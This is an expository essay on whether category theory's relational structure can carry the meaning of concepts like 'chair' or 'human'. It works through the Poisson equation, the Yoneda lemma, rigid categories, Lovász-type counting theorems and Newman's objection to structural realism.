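# Whether morphisms and relational structure can carry the meaning of real-world concepts

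## The question: can a pattern of relations say what a chair is?

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by the links between them, rather than by what is inside them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded it in the 1940s, and others have since extended it from algebra and topology to physics, computer science and the study of concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in the discussion under his beginner's introduction to the subject that he did not see how category theory could represent the abstractions people use about the real world. He was unsure that the links, called morphisms, can capture everything such an abstraction means. His example was the Poisson equation, which physicists use for gravity, electric charge and many other things.

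A commenter had suggested that a natural transformation, one of the theory's basic constructions, relates the various uses of the equation to each other. Wentworth asked to see how, and the commenter promised to try to write it up better. Wentworth also complained more broadly that applied category theorists often show that they can put a subject into their language and then do little with the result. Another reader suspected that real-world categories are so murky that any morphism between them will be wrong some of the time. In the theory's favor, one participant reported that failing to put a loose idea in categorical form had often exposed a mistake in it. The thread left Wentworth's question open, but his example can be worked through with a few definitions.

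### The basic vocabulary

A category is a collection of objects and morphisms, where a morphism is a directed link from one object to another. Chimes lists three conditions in *Category theory*. Morphisms that meet end to end compose, so f from X to Y and g from Y to Z yield a morphism g∘f from X to Z. Composition is associative, so h∘(g∘f) equals (h∘g)∘f. Every object X also has an identity morphism, 1_X, and composing it with another morphism leaves that morphism unchanged.

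Wentworth used air travel as an example in his introduction. The objects are airports, and a morphism is a trip, which is a list of flights that each leave from where the last one landed. A flight from New York to Atlanta composes with a flight from Atlanta to Los Angeles to make a trip from New York to Los Angeles. The identity morphism of an airport is the trip on which the traveller stays there.

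An isomorphism is a morphism that another morphism can undo. A morphism f from X to Y is an isomorphism if some g from Y to X satisfies g∘f = 1_X and f∘g = 1_Y. If the morphisms between airports are lists of flights, only the empty list at each airport is an isomorphism, because flying out and back gives a list of two flights. But suppose a traveller cares only where a trip starts and ends, and counts any two trips with the same endpoints as equal. Then flying from New York to Los Angeles and back equals staying in New York, and the two airports are isomorphic. Isomorphic objects have the same categorical properties, so those properties can't distinguish the two airports, however different the cities are. The distinctions we can draw within a category therefore depend on which morphisms its maker included and which ones the maker treated as equal.

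A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. For example, one functor sends each airport to its country and each trip to its sequence of border crossings. A flight from New York to Atlanta crosses no border, so it goes to the identity morphism of the United States. A functor may discard detail in this way, as long as what remains still composes correctly.

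A natural transformation turns one functor into another. Take two functors F and G with the same source and the same target. For every object X of the source, the transformation supplies a morphism α_X from F(X) to G(X), and for every morphism f from X to Y these have to satisfy

G(f)∘α_X = α_Y∘F(f).

Wentworth's example was a pot of water. F represents each state of the pot by the positions and momenta of all its molecules, G represents it by the temperature and flow in small cells, and α averages the fine description to produce the coarse one. The equation means that a physicist can get the same answer by stirring in the molecular model and then averaging, or by averaging first and then stirring in the fluid model. Category theorists say that such a square of arrows commutes. The same kind of square appears in *abstractions as morphisms between co algebras*, another attempt to describe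 abstraction this way. Addition complicates the square there because it takes two inputs, and the abstraction has to act on each separately.

### The Poisson equation, worked through

The Poisson equation is Δφ = f, where φ is a potential, f is the source that produces it, and Δ is the Laplace operator, which measures how much the value at a point differs from the values around it. On a network of points, Δ is exactly the weighted average over a point's neighbours minus the value at the point. In Newtonian gravity the equation is Δφ = 4πGρ, where ρ is mass density. In electrostatics it is Δφ = −ρ/ε₀, where ρ is charge density.

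*A diagrammatic view of differential equations in physics* (Patterson, Baas and colleagues, 2022) develops a rigorous way to write such equations as diagrams. It defines a diagram as a functor from a small category, called the shape, to a category of spaces and operators. An arrow labeled f from x to y stands for the equation y = f(x). The shape for the Poisson equation has just two objects, Potential and Source, and one arrow from Potential to Source.

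Gravity is one functor out of this shape. It sends both objects to the space of smooth functions on three-dimensional space, and the arrow to the operator Δ/(4πG), which turns a gravitational potential into a mass density. Electrostatics is another. It sends both objects to the same space, but the arrow to −ε₀Δ, which turns an electric potential into a charge density.

We can define a natural transformation from gravity to electrostatics by leaving the potential's numerical values unchanged and multiplying the source by −4πGε₀. The gravity path takes φ to Δφ/(4πG), which the multiplication turns into −ε₀Δφ. The electrostatics path takes φ to −ε₀Δφ directly. The square therefore commutes, and the commenter's suggestion holds up, at least for these two uses of the equation.

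Both steps are reversible, so the two functors are isomorphic, and category theory alone can't determine which one concerns mass and which concerns charge. Charge comes in two signs and mass does not, and one could capture this difference by allowing only non-negative sources on the gravitational side, which breaks the match. Some of the meaning that seemed lost was therefore only structure that the first attempt had left out. But the label "gravitational" also depends on people having dropped weights and watched planets, and further restricting a space of functions can't replace those observations.

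Patterson and colleagues write that diagrams *present* physical theories, rather than that they *are* physical theories, because quite different diagrams can present what physicists would regard as one theory. Their treatment of diffusion shows that one diagram can also describe different phenomena. For a material of constant diffusivity k, the diffusion equation takes the shape of two parallel arrows, one for change over time and one for kΔ, and has the same form as the heat equation. The letter C stands for a concentration because they define it that way in the accompanying text, and the arrows would be the same if it stood for a temperature.

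### Three things that "meaning" covers

Wentworth's question is hard to answer with yes or no, partly because the "meaning" of a concept like "chair" covers several things.

One part of a concept's meaning is its place among other concepts. A chair is a kind of seat, it usually has a back, it goes with a table, and it holds one person. Somebody could learn all this from books without ever seeing a chair.

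Another is reference, the link between the word and the things in the world it stands for, in this case the actual chairs in kitchens and offices. A complete list of those chairs would give today's reference of "chair" but would include nothing about backs or tables.

We also need a rule for applying the concept to new cases. The inventory doesn't settle whether something a furniture designer builds tomorrow will be a chair, and somebody has to decide whether a beanbag is one, or a tree stump with a back carved into it. Philosophers discuss borderline cases under the name "vagueness" and cases nobody has foreseen under the name "open texture".

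The meaning of "human" has the same three parts, with more at stake. Its place in the pattern of relations includes being a kind of animal, having parents and being able to make promises. Its reference is the people who exist. The rule for applying the word is hard to apply to embryos, or to a body whose heart a machine keeps beating after the brain has died. In the Poisson example, the isomorphism between gravity and electrostatics preserved each quantity's place but not its reference.

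A very small category makes "place" exact. Let the objects be four concepts and let an arrow mean "is a kind of":

```
Chair
      ↘
        Seat  →  Furniture
      ↗
Stool
```

Composition adds an arrow from Chair to Furniture and one from Stool to Furniture, which makes nine morphisms with the four identities. There is never more than one arrow from one object to another, so this is a partial order, which Chimes gives as a standard case of a category whose morphisms are not functions. Furniture is the only object to which every object has exactly one arrow. Seat is also easy to single out. Chair and Stool can't be told apart by their arrows, because each has its identity, one arrow to Seat and one to Furniture, so exchanging their names would leave the pattern unchanged.

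### The relational view and the grounding objection

According to the relational view, a concept's relations to other concepts or things determine its meaning. The view has done best in mathematics. Chimes explains that objects in a category have no internal structure, and that we know them only by which morphisms begin and end at them and how those morphisms compose, much as a programmer can use software through its interface without seeing the code. The view also draws on the Yoneda lemma, which many readers take to show that an object's morphisms fix what it is. In *Changing minds*, Collard extends the view to knowledge in general by treating a creature's model of the world as a category whose objects are its concepts and whose morphisms are all the ways in which it knows two concepts to be related. A defender can grant that the furniture diagram fails to separate chairs from stools, but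 blame this on the diagram having only four concepts and one relation. Adding backs, tables, carpenters, offices and sore legs, with their relations, would break the symmetry. The defender can then argue that someone who knew how chairs relate to everything else would have nothing left to learn about them. Anyone who disagrees needs to give an example of what is left, and any example is likely to turn out to be another relation.

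The grounding objection is that relations among symbols mean nothing about the world unless something other than those relations connects some of the symbols to it. If the four names in the diagram are erased, the remaining dots and arrows fit Sparrow, Robin, Bird and Animal just as well. Adding dots for backs and tables may well make the pattern fit fewer things, but whether it fits still depends on something outside it, and its arrows only connect dots to other dots. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, put the objection into categorical form. They draw two routes from a person's situation to propositions about the world. The person can read and interpret texts, or prompt a language model and interpret its output. A separate arrow, which they call experience, runs from people directly to the world, as when somebody sees that snow is white.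 The model's route has no such arrow. On their account, the model's sentences are about snow only because people with experience of snow wrote the training texts and a person interprets the answers.

The objection applies to more than language models. Floridi and colleagues represent the world as a set, W, and experience as a relation between W and another set. Formally, this relation is an arrow like any other. It represents perception because they introduce it that way to readers who perceive things, so the diagram describes grounding but doesn't provide it.

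The strength of the objection therefore depends on which relations the relational view admits. If they all run between concepts, the objection looks very strong. If some run from concepts to things, a defender may be able to answer it, but must explain how those relations pick out the right things. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* offers the beginnings of an explanation. It proposes that an abstraction summarises the information in a part of the world that matters far away from that part, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same summaries. A concept formed in this way would be tied to its part of the world from the start. The hypothesis may be false. Even if it is true, the tie comes from the process that made the summary, and a category drawn up afterwards would only record it.

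This question matters in practice to anyone who writes down values. A regulation that entitles every cashier to a chair is about objects that can hold a person's weight, and a rule against killing humans is about people. If the meaning of "human" in that rule were only a place in a pattern of relations, anything else in the same place would fit the word equally well, and someone could obey the rule perfectly while protecting the wrong things. Tying the word to the people alive when the rule is written would not help much, because the rule also has to cover people born later.

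## What the Yoneda lemma proves and what it takes for granted

People who hold the relational view often appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem about the morphisms into an object. Smithe (2023), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, discusses the lemma under the heading "Knowing a thing by its relationships", and Math3ma's *The Yoneda Lemma* traces category theorists' heavy emphasis on morphisms to it. Researchers have also applied it to colour experience and to text. Its proof is a few lines long and uses only the definitions of category, functor and natural transformation. The proof uses no facts about chairs or people, so we should be careful about drawing conclusions about them from the lemma.

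### Views of an object

Let A be an object of a category C. For each object B, C(B,A) is the set of morphisms from B to A. Leinster (2000), in *The Yoneda Lemma*, suggests thinking of this set as A viewed from B. Each morphism g from B′ to B gives a function from C(B,A) to C(B′,A) that sends f to f∘g. The hom-functor C(-,A) consists of all these sets and functions.

The functions run the opposite way from the morphisms behind them. C(-,A) is therefore a functor on the opposite category, C^op, which has the same objects as C but with every arrow reversed. Its values lie in Set, the category of sets and functions. Let F be any functor from C^op to Set. The Yoneda lemma is the statement that

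natural transformations from C(-,A) to F correspond one to one to elements of F(A).

The textbook section *The Yoneda lemma* warns that newcomers usually have trouble understanding this question, though the proof needs no ingenuity. In an example adapted from Leinster, let the objects of C be regions on a map, with one arrow from V to U whenever V lies inside U. Let F(U) be the set of all possible temperature charts of U. A chart of France restricts to a chart of Brittany, so the arrow from Brittany to France yields a function from F(France) to F(Brittany). To give a natural transformation from C(-,France) to F, we choose a chart for every region inside France, so that the chart for a region always restricts to the chart for any smaller region inside it. The chart for France determines all the others, so the natural transformations correspond one-to-one with the possible charts of France.

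### The proof

The general argument works the same way, with the identity morphism 1_A of A in place of France. Let α be a natural transformation from C(-,A) to F. Its component α_A is a function from C(A,A) to F(A), and applying it to 1_A gives an element a = α_A(1_A) of F(A).

Now take any morphism f from B to A. Because α is natural, two routes from C(A,A) to F(B) agree. Start both of them at 1_A. One route composes with f, which gives 1_A∘f = f, and then applies α_B. The other applies α_A, which gives a, and then applies F(f). Hence

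α_B(f) = F(f)(a).

This holds for every f, so the single element a fixes all the values of α.

For the converse, start with any element a of F(A) and use the same equation to define α. We need to check that the result is natural. If g runs from B′ to B, then

α_B′(f∘g) = F(f∘g)(a) = F(g)(F(f)(a)) = F(g)(α_B(f)),

which is the condition we wanted. We also get a back when we evaluate α at the identity, because F(1_A) leaves every element of F(A) where it is. So each element of F(A) yields exactly one natural transformation, and each natural transformation comes from exactly one element. The full lemma adds that this correspondence is itself natural in A and F, which the arguments below don't need.

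*Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics* (2019) explains the lemma by noting that we can observe an object A without losing any information by mapping it to itself with the identity. This makes A one of the viewpoints from which we look at A, so the proof does not establish the slogan that a thing's relations to *other* things fix what it is.

### When two objects look the same from everywhere

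The relational view relies on the corollary for the case where F is C(-,B). Then F(A) is C(A,B), so the natural transformations from C(-,A) to C(-,B) correspond to the morphisms from A to B. If α corresponds to f, the equation above becomes α_X(h) = f∘h for every morphism h from X to A.

Suppose that α is a natural isomorphism, with inverse β. Let f = α_A(1_A), a morphism from A to B, and let g = β_B(1_B), a morphism from B to A. Since β undoes α,

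1_A = β_A(α_A(1_A)) = β_A(f) = g∘f.

The same reasoning with A and B exchanged gives f∘g = 1_B, so f is an isomorphism. Conversely, if f is an isomorphism with inverse g, then composing with f sends each morphism X → A to a morphism X → B, and composing with g sends it back. Therefore A and B are isomorphic exactly when C(-,A) and C(-,B) are naturally isomorphic.

In Leinster's words, two objects are the same if and only if "they look the same from all viewpoints". This result holds in every category, including any that someone makes up, so people who think that concepts are nodes in a web of relations should be cautious about it, even though it understandably appeals to them.

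### Somebody has already chosen the morphisms

Suppose a category has three objects, Chair, Human and Tuesday, and its only morphisms are identities. The hom-functor of Chair has one element at Chair and none at the other objects, and the same pattern holds for Human and Tuesday. No two of these functors are isomorphic, and no two of the objects are, so the corollary holds. But all six permutations of the objects preserve every relation, so somebody who knew everything about this category would know only that it has three distinct objects.

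If the same objects instead have exactly one morphism from each object to each object, Chair and Human are isomorphic, as New York and Los Angeles are when trips with the same endpoints count as the same morphism. Both hom-functors assign a one-element set to every object, so the corollary still holds. The differences between chairs and humans disappeared because of how the morphisms were chosen.

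A similar loss can occur in categories that look more sensible than these two. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?*, Weatherall (2018) asks whether the category of a physical theory's models captures the theory's structure. He invents two small theories. In Baubles, there are two shiny things, one red and one blue. Its models are ordered pairs of distinct things, and its morphisms are the one-to-one matchings that preserve the order. In Directions, the cardinal directions form a two-dimensional vector space in which north and east are physically special. Its models are two-dimensional vector spaces with an ordered basis, and its morphisms are the invertible linear maps that preserve the basis.

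In both cases there is exactly one morphism from any model to any other. The two categories are therefore equivalent, meaning that a functor between them matches the morphisms between each pair of objects one to one and reaches every object up to isomorphism. Both are also equivalent to a category with one object and one morphism, even though a model of Baubles has two elements and a model of Directions has infinitely many. The category captures what is inside a model only if the morphisms reflect it.

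Sometimes the morphisms reflect a great deal about the objects. In Set, the one-element set is the only object, up to isomorphism, to which every object has exactly one morphism, so we can find it without looking inside any set. Call it 1. A function from 1 to a set S picks out one element of S, so the morphisms from 1 to S correspond to the elements of S. Weatherall uses this example to answer a worry that the philosopher Laurenz Hudetz and others have raised, that somebody could take giraffes as objects and choose the morphisms between them so that the result is equivalent to the category of groups. Weatherall replies that if the morphisms already carry all of the group structure, it doesn't matter that somebody calls the objects giraffes.

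This is a good answer for someone who wants to study groups, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about giraffes, because the arrows contain nothing about giraffes. Newman and Putnam gave general proofs based on the same kind of freedom in their arguments about reinterpreting a structure in the world.

### The other objects already have names

The lemma depends on labels even when everyone agrees on the morphisms. The small furniture category, whose arrows mean "is a kind of", illustrates this. The table gives the number of morphisms in each hom-set, and each column describes one hom-functor.

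| Viewed from | C(-,Chair) | C(-,Stool) | C(-,Seat) | C(-,Furniture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Furniture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for Chair and Stool differ. A natural isomorphism between them would have to match a one-element set with an empty set in the top row, which is impossible. By the corollary, Chair and Stool are not isomorphic, even though exchanging their names leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged.

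To compare two hom-functors, we compare their sets row by row, so we need to know which row is which. Swapping the first two rows of the table and also the first two columns leaves the table unchanged. Neither Chair nor Stool receives an arrow from Seat or Furniture, so they differ only in the rows for Chair and Stool. Someone trying to find out which dot in the unlabelled pattern is Chair can't use that difference, because they would already need to know which dot is Chair.

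The defender of the relational view proposed to break such symmetries by adding more concepts, but adding concepts can also restore them. If we add Armchair, with an arrow to Chair and the further arrows that composition requires, then Chair has a concept beneath it and Stool does not. The two can no longer be exchanged, and every object has a position of its own. If we then add Bar Stool, with an arrow to Stool, the symmetry returns, because we can exchange Chair with Stool and Armchair with Bar Stool at the same time. The six-concept category therefore leaves more undecided than the five-concept one.

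I do not expect a real vocabulary to be so tidy. People have different numbers of words for kinds of chair and kinds of stool, and they relate chairs and stools to different rooms, trades and postures. The defender's guess that a rich enough web has no symmetries is therefore plausible. But it is a guess about the actual web, and the Yoneda lemma does not support it, because the lemma also holds in webs full of symmetries.

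### Autoequivalences and rigid categories

The exchange of Chair and Stool is a small example of an autoequivalence, which is an equivalence between a category and itself. An autoequivalence T matches the morphisms from X to Y one to one with the morphisms from T(X) to T(Y), respects composition, and reaches every object up to isomorphism. It preserves the pattern of relations but may change which object occupies which position in it. A category is rigid if every autoequivalence is naturally isomorphic to the identity functor, which leaves everything in place. In a rigid category, an autoequivalence can send an object only to something isomorphic to it, so objects that are not isomorphic cannot share a position. The AGQ CDT Blog's *Rigid Objects* uses the word in this sense, as does *The Category of Locales is Rigid* (2011), which proves the property for the category of locales, an algebraic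 stand-in for spaces. Weatherall calls the same condition the 'G' property, after Bob Geroch, who proposed it.

Set is rigid. Let T be an autoequivalence of Set, and let 1 be a one-element set. The morphisms alone determine which sets have one element, so T(1) also has one element. The elements of a set S correspond to the morphisms from 1 to S. T maps these bijectively to the morphisms from T(1) to T(S), which correspond to the elements of T(S). This gives a bijection between S and T(S), which is an isomorphism in Set. Each step is natural in S, so T is naturally isomorphic to the identity functor.

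The category of partially ordered sets is not rigid. Its objects are sets with a partial order, such as the furniture diagram, and its morphisms are the functions that preserve order. Let T reverse the order on every object. A function that preserves the original orders also preserves the reversed ones, so T keeps every morphism. But the furniture diagram has one element at the top and two at the bottom, so it is not isomorphic to its reversal. Someone who knew every order-preserving function between every two ordered sets, but had no labels, could not tell the furniture diagram from its reversal.

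Monoids have the same problem. A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. Consider three commands to a lamp: do nothing, turn red, turn green. We multiply two commands by carrying out the left one and then the right one, so "red" times "green" equals "green" and the lamp keeps the last colour. Reversing the multiplication gives a monoid in which the lamp keeps the first colour, and no renaming of the commands turns one monoid into the other. Yet reversing every monoid at once preserves all the morphisms between them. The AGQ CDT Blog gives monoids, partially ordered sets and rings as its examples of categories that are not rigid for this reason. A ring also has an addition, and reversing its multiplication changes the ring only if the order of multiplication matters. Groups don't have this problem, because sending each element to its inverse turns ab into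 b⁻¹a⁻¹, which makes every group isomorphic to its own reversal.

Weatherall thinks the category of rings may lose nothing by not being rigid. Whether we read a product from left to right or from right to left is in a sense a convention, and the autoequivalence may simply reflect this. He takes a different view of general relativity. Physicists and philosophers often represent the theory by a category of spacetimes whose only morphisms are isometries, the maps that match two spacetimes perfectly. Many spacetimes have no symmetry at all, so each of these has only its identity morphism and the isometries between it and its exact copies. We can swap any two of them, along with their copies, and preserve every morphism, even though the two may be quite different universes. Adding morphisms that embed one spacetime in another might help, but Weatherall doubts it, though he says he has no proof.

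One autoequivalence exchanges rings that may differ only by convention, and another exchanges spacetimes that represent different universes. We can tell these cases apart because we know what rings and spacetimes are, which we did not learn from the morphisms.

Rigidity would still be valuable. If two people's concepts formed equivalent rigid categories, there would be only one way to match them, up to natural isomorphism, and the two people could in principle find it without exchanging labels. But they would only have matched their concepts with each other's. Baubles and Directions are both rigid, since all the models of each are isomorphic, yet we can still match pairs of shiny things with vector spaces.

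### How few viewpoints will do

The corollary requires the view from every object, which is a demanding condition for learning a real-world concept such as "chair". Often far fewer views are enough. Leinster points out that in Set, the view from the one-element set determines a set up to isomorphism, because only the number of elements matters.

Groups need more than one viewpoint, and he works through what single viewpoints reveal. The trivial group, which has one element, has exactly one morphism to every group, so it reveals nothing. The integers under addition, Z, have one morphism to a group for each element of that group, so counting these morphisms reveals only the group's size. For a prime p, counting morphisms from Z/p, the group of remainders modulo p, reveals how many elements of order p a group has. For example, the group of remainders modulo 4, Z/4, and the group of pairs Z/2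 × Z/2 both have four elements, so Z has four morphisms to each. But Z/2 has two morphisms to Z/4 and four to Z/2 × Z/2, so these counts distinguish the two groups.

A subcategory D of C is full if it contains some of the objects of C and all the morphisms among them. It is also dense if, for every A and B in C, the morphisms from A to B correspond exactly to the natural transformations from A's hom-functor to B's, with both functors restricted to D. The proof of the corollary then works with the objects of D, or probes, as the only viewpoints.

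For groups, a single probe is dense. The free group on two generators, F₂, consists of all expressions in two symbols x and y and their inverses, with no equations beyond those that hold in every group. A morphism from F₂ to a group A amounts to a choice of two elements of A, one for x and one for y. The number of such choices again determines only the size of A. However, one morphism from F₂ to itself sends x to xy and y to y, and composing with it turns the choice (a, b) into (ab, b). The view from F₂ therefore contains the multiplication table of A, as long as we know which morphism from F₂ to itself is which.

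Monoids show why that condition matters. The free monoid on two generators, x and y, plays the same part for them, and reversing the order of multiplication in every monoid leaves it unchanged up to isomorphism. But the reversal swaps the morphism that sends x to xy with the one that sends x to yx, and this swap is enough to reverse every other monoid. We must therefore recognise the morphisms from the probe to itself as well as the probe.

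In the furniture category, Chair, Stool and Furniture together are dense. We can leave out Seat because it is the only object that receives arrows from Chair and Stool but not from Furniture. We can't leave out Chair or Stool, because neither receives an arrow from any other object, and we would have no arrows into the omitted one to examine. This saves one probe out of four, and the remaining three include both objects we had trouble identifying.

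Probes can also go in the other direction, as morphisms out of the object under study. Math3ma mentions the Sierpinski space, which has two points, only one of which forms an open set by itself. The continuous maps from a space X to this one space determine the topology of X.

### Counting instead of matching

A natural isomorphism between hom-functors has to match individual morphisms in a way that respects composition. In some finite settings, it is enough to count morphisms. László Lovász proved in 1967 that two finite relational structures A and B, such as graphs, are isomorphic if and only if every finite structure X has as many morphisms to A as to B. In *Lovász-Type Theorems and Game Comonads* (2021), Dawar, Jakl and Reggio note that this result differs from the Yoneda lemma because it does not require naturality.

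Aleš Pultr extended the result to a large class of categories in 1973. His theorem requires finitely many morphisms between any two objects, finitely many subobjects of each object, and a suitable way to split every morphism into a step that merges things and a step that embeds the result. Dawar and colleagues prove a version with somewhat different conditions. nLab's *Combinatorial category* calls a category "combinatorial" if its sets of morphisms are finite and the numbers of morphisms determine each object up to isomorphism.

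In *Counting Algebraic Structures*, Baez (2023) calls a version for finite algebras the "Super-Yoneda Lemma" and quotes a short proof by Omar Antolín. The proof for graphs starts by supposing that every finite graph X has as many morphisms to A as to B, where a morphism is a function on vertices that sends joined vertices to joined vertices. We first count the injective morphisms, which never send two vertices to the same vertex. A morphism from X that sends vertices u and v to the same vertex amounts to a morphism from the graph we get by gluing u and v together. We can therefore start with all the morphisms from X and subtract those from the glued graphs, correcting for the ones we subtract more than once. These counts all agree for A and B, so X has as many injective morphisms to A as to B.

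Now let X be A. The identity is an injective morphism from A to A, so there is at least one injective morphism from A to B. Likewise, there is one from B to A. Because the graphs are finite, they have the same number of vertices and the same number of edges, so an injective morphism between them is an isomorphism. The argument again depends on the identity morphism and on including A among its own viewpoints.

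The theorem fails without finiteness. One counterexample is the pair Z and Z², the groups of integers and of pairs of integers. A morphism from a group X to Z² is a pair of morphisms from X to Z, so the number of morphisms to Z² is the square of the number to Z. If the only morphism from X to Z sends everything to zero, both numbers are one. Otherwise the number of morphisms to Z is infinite, since we can multiply a nonzero morphism by any integer, and squaring an infinite number leaves it unchanged. The counts therefore agree for every group X, although the Yoneda lemma still distinguishes Z from Z². The two groups are not isomorphic, because a single element generates Z but not Z².

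Counting morphisms also requires labels. Lovász's theorem compares the number of morphisms from X to A with the number from the same X to B. In the furniture table, a reader can use the counts to tell Chair from Stool only by knowing which concept each row represents.

### A pair of graphs that trees can't tell apart

Let one graph be a six-cycle, which is six vertices joined in a ring, and the other be two separate triangles. Both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours. We can count morphisms to find out which probes separate them.

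A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A morphism from a tree with n vertices to either graph can send the tree's first vertex to any of six vertices. We then work outwards along the branches, and each new vertex must go to a neighbour of the vertex where we sent the one before it, which leaves two choices. So there are 6·2^(n−1) morphisms to each graph, because both graphs have six vertices with two neighbours each.

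A triangle, however, has no morphisms to the six-cycle, because no three-step walk around the ring ends where it started. It has six morphisms to each of the two separate triangles, one for each ordering of the three corners, for a total of twelve.

| Probe | Morphisms to the six-cycle | Morphisms to two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| One vertex | 6 | 6 |
| Two joined vertices | 12 | 12 |
| Path of three vertices | 24 | 24 |
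| Tree with n vertices | 6·2^(n−1) | 6·2^(n−1) |
| Square | 36 | 36 |
| Triangle | 0 | 12 |

We could count morphisms from all of the infinitely many trees without learning that one of the graphs is in two pieces. The defender proposes to keep adding relations, but might add infinitely many without including one of the right kind, even though a single one would be enough.

Zdeněk Dvořák worked out in 2010 exactly which graphs such restricted probes can distinguish. His theorem uses tree-width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree with at least one edge has tree-width 1, and a triangle has tree-width 2. As Dawar and colleagues explain, two graphs have the same counts from all graphs of tree-width at most k exactly when the standard k-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test fails to separate them. For k = 1, the test gives every vertex the same colour, then repeatedly gives different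 colours to vertices whose neighbours have different combinations of colours. In the six-cycle and the two triangles, every vertex has two neighbours of the same colour, so all the vertices keep the same colour and the test cannot separate the graphs.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of logic. Two graphs agree on the counts from all probes of tree-width at most k exactly when they satisfy the same sentences in a language that has "and", "not", "there are at least m vertices such that" and a symbol for being joined, where each sentence uses at most k + 1 variables. Two variables are not enough to separate the two triangles from the six-cycle. With three, we can say that some three vertices are all joined to each other, which is true only of the triangles. In 2020, Martin Grohe proved a similar result that limits how deeply the "there are" phrases can be nested, instead of limiting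 the number of variables.

Choosing a class of probes therefore amounts to choosing a language, and two things will have the same counts if they differ only in ways the language can't express. For finite graphs, we know which language goes with which probes. Nobody has a comparable theorem for chairs, so anyone who describes chairs by their relations has to test whether the chosen relations miss differences, as the trees did, or detect them, as the triangle did.

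## Newman's and Putnam's proofs that structure fits too many things

Even if somebody found relations that captured every difference between chairs and everything else, the resulting pattern would still fit collections of things that include no chairs. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, proved the general result in a 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell, and Hilary Putnam later used the same construction to ask what makes a word refer to anything. Neither was writing about categories, but their proofs apply to them because "f starts at X" and "h is the composite of f and g" are relations like any other.

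### What Russell claimed

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell distinguished percepts, the events in a person's experience, from the outside events that cause them. He thought we know the qualities of percepts directly but have to infer everything about their causes. When we hear notes of different pitches, we may assume that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but we can't tell which respect. He concluded that "it is only structure that we can validly infer". Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, likens this knowledge of structure to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a friend's description.

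Russell thought we know chairs, among other things, only in this way. Frigg and Votsis (2011) explain in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* that a structuralism that starts from our sensations counts chairs, tables and rabbits as unobservable, along with neutrinos. Philosophers with such views call themselves structural realists, and many later ones apply the claim only to things nobody can observe with the unaided senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) credits John Worrall with bringing the position into current philosophy of science in 1989. Worrall pointed out that physicists dropped Fresnel's ether but kept the form of his equations for light, and he proposed that we believe only the claims theories make about structure.

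Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are not people and a line is nothing like an acquaintance.

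### Newman's theorem

Newman reads Russell as claiming that there is some relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R. Newman replies that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis (2003) gives a formal proof due to the philosopher Jeff Ketland.

Let U be a set with a relation R, and let V be any set with at least as many members. Choose a function r that sends different members of U to different members of V. Now define a relation R′ on V:

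R′ holds between r(a) and r(b) exactly when R holds between a and b,

and R′ holds in no other case. The function r then matches R with R′, because we defined R′ to make it do so. If U has several relations, we carry each of them across in the same way. If V has exactly as many members as U, the copy uses up all of V.

The furniture category has four objects, so any four things will do for V. Let r send Chair to a teaspoon, Stool to a wasp, Seat to the Moon and Furniture to Belgium. The relation "is a kind of" becomes a relation that holds in these cases:

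| "Is a kind of" holds between | The new relation holds between |
|---|---|
| Chair and Seat | the teaspoon and the Moon |
| Stool and Seat | the wasp and the Moon |
| Seat and Furniture | the Moon and Belgium |
| Chair and Furniture | the teaspoon and Belgium |
| Stool and Furniture | the wasp and Belgium |
| each concept and itself | each thing and itself |

These nine pairs form a category with Belgium in Furniture's place, and every fact about hom-sets in the furniture category has a counterpart here. If somebody tells us only that four things stand in *some* relation that has the furniture structure, we learn only that there are four of them.

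### Why removing symmetries does not help

The defender of the relational view wanted to add concepts until no two could be swapped. Adding Armchair beneath Chair achieved this, since no autoequivalence of the resulting category moves anything. But we can also add a fifth thing to the other collection, such as a sonnet, with an arrow to the teaspoon and the further arrows that composition requires. The five things then form a pattern that, like the original, has no symmetry.

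Removing symmetries makes the problem slightly worse, because a pattern with fewer symmetries fits the same things in more ways. There are 24 ways to match the four original concepts with four things, but exchanging Chair and Stool leaves the relation unchanged, so these matchings produce only 12 different relations. The five-concept pattern has no symmetries, so its 120 matchings with five things produce 120 different relations. In general, a pattern with n members and s symmetries (counting the one that leaves everything in place) produces n!/s different relations on the same n things.

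A structure's lack of symmetry determines which object goes in which position only if we already know the relation. Frigg and Votsis describe a structure with three members in a strict order. Three people of different heights have this structure under "taller than", and so do three books under "more expensive than" and three suitcases under "heavier than". The three people fit the structure in only one way if we know the relation is "taller than", but in six ways if the relation isn't specified.

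### Some relation, or this relation

In a footnote, Newman describes a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs have never met. Acquaintance in this society forms a ring. Four people make six pairs, and each pair may or may not be acquainted, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. The claim that acquaintance forms a ring is true in only three of them. The claim that some relation among the four people forms a ring is true in all 64, because we can always list four pairs that form one.

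Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, finds a similar ambiguity in Russell. On one reading, Russell thinks that we know only what remains of a theory when we replace all its non-logical terms with "there is some property or relation", which is how many things there are. On the other reading, we know the world's structure up to isomorphism, meaning how the relations between objects are arranged but not which objects they relate. Lutz considers this knowledge far from trivial. On this second reading, Newman's objection only restates what structural realists believe.

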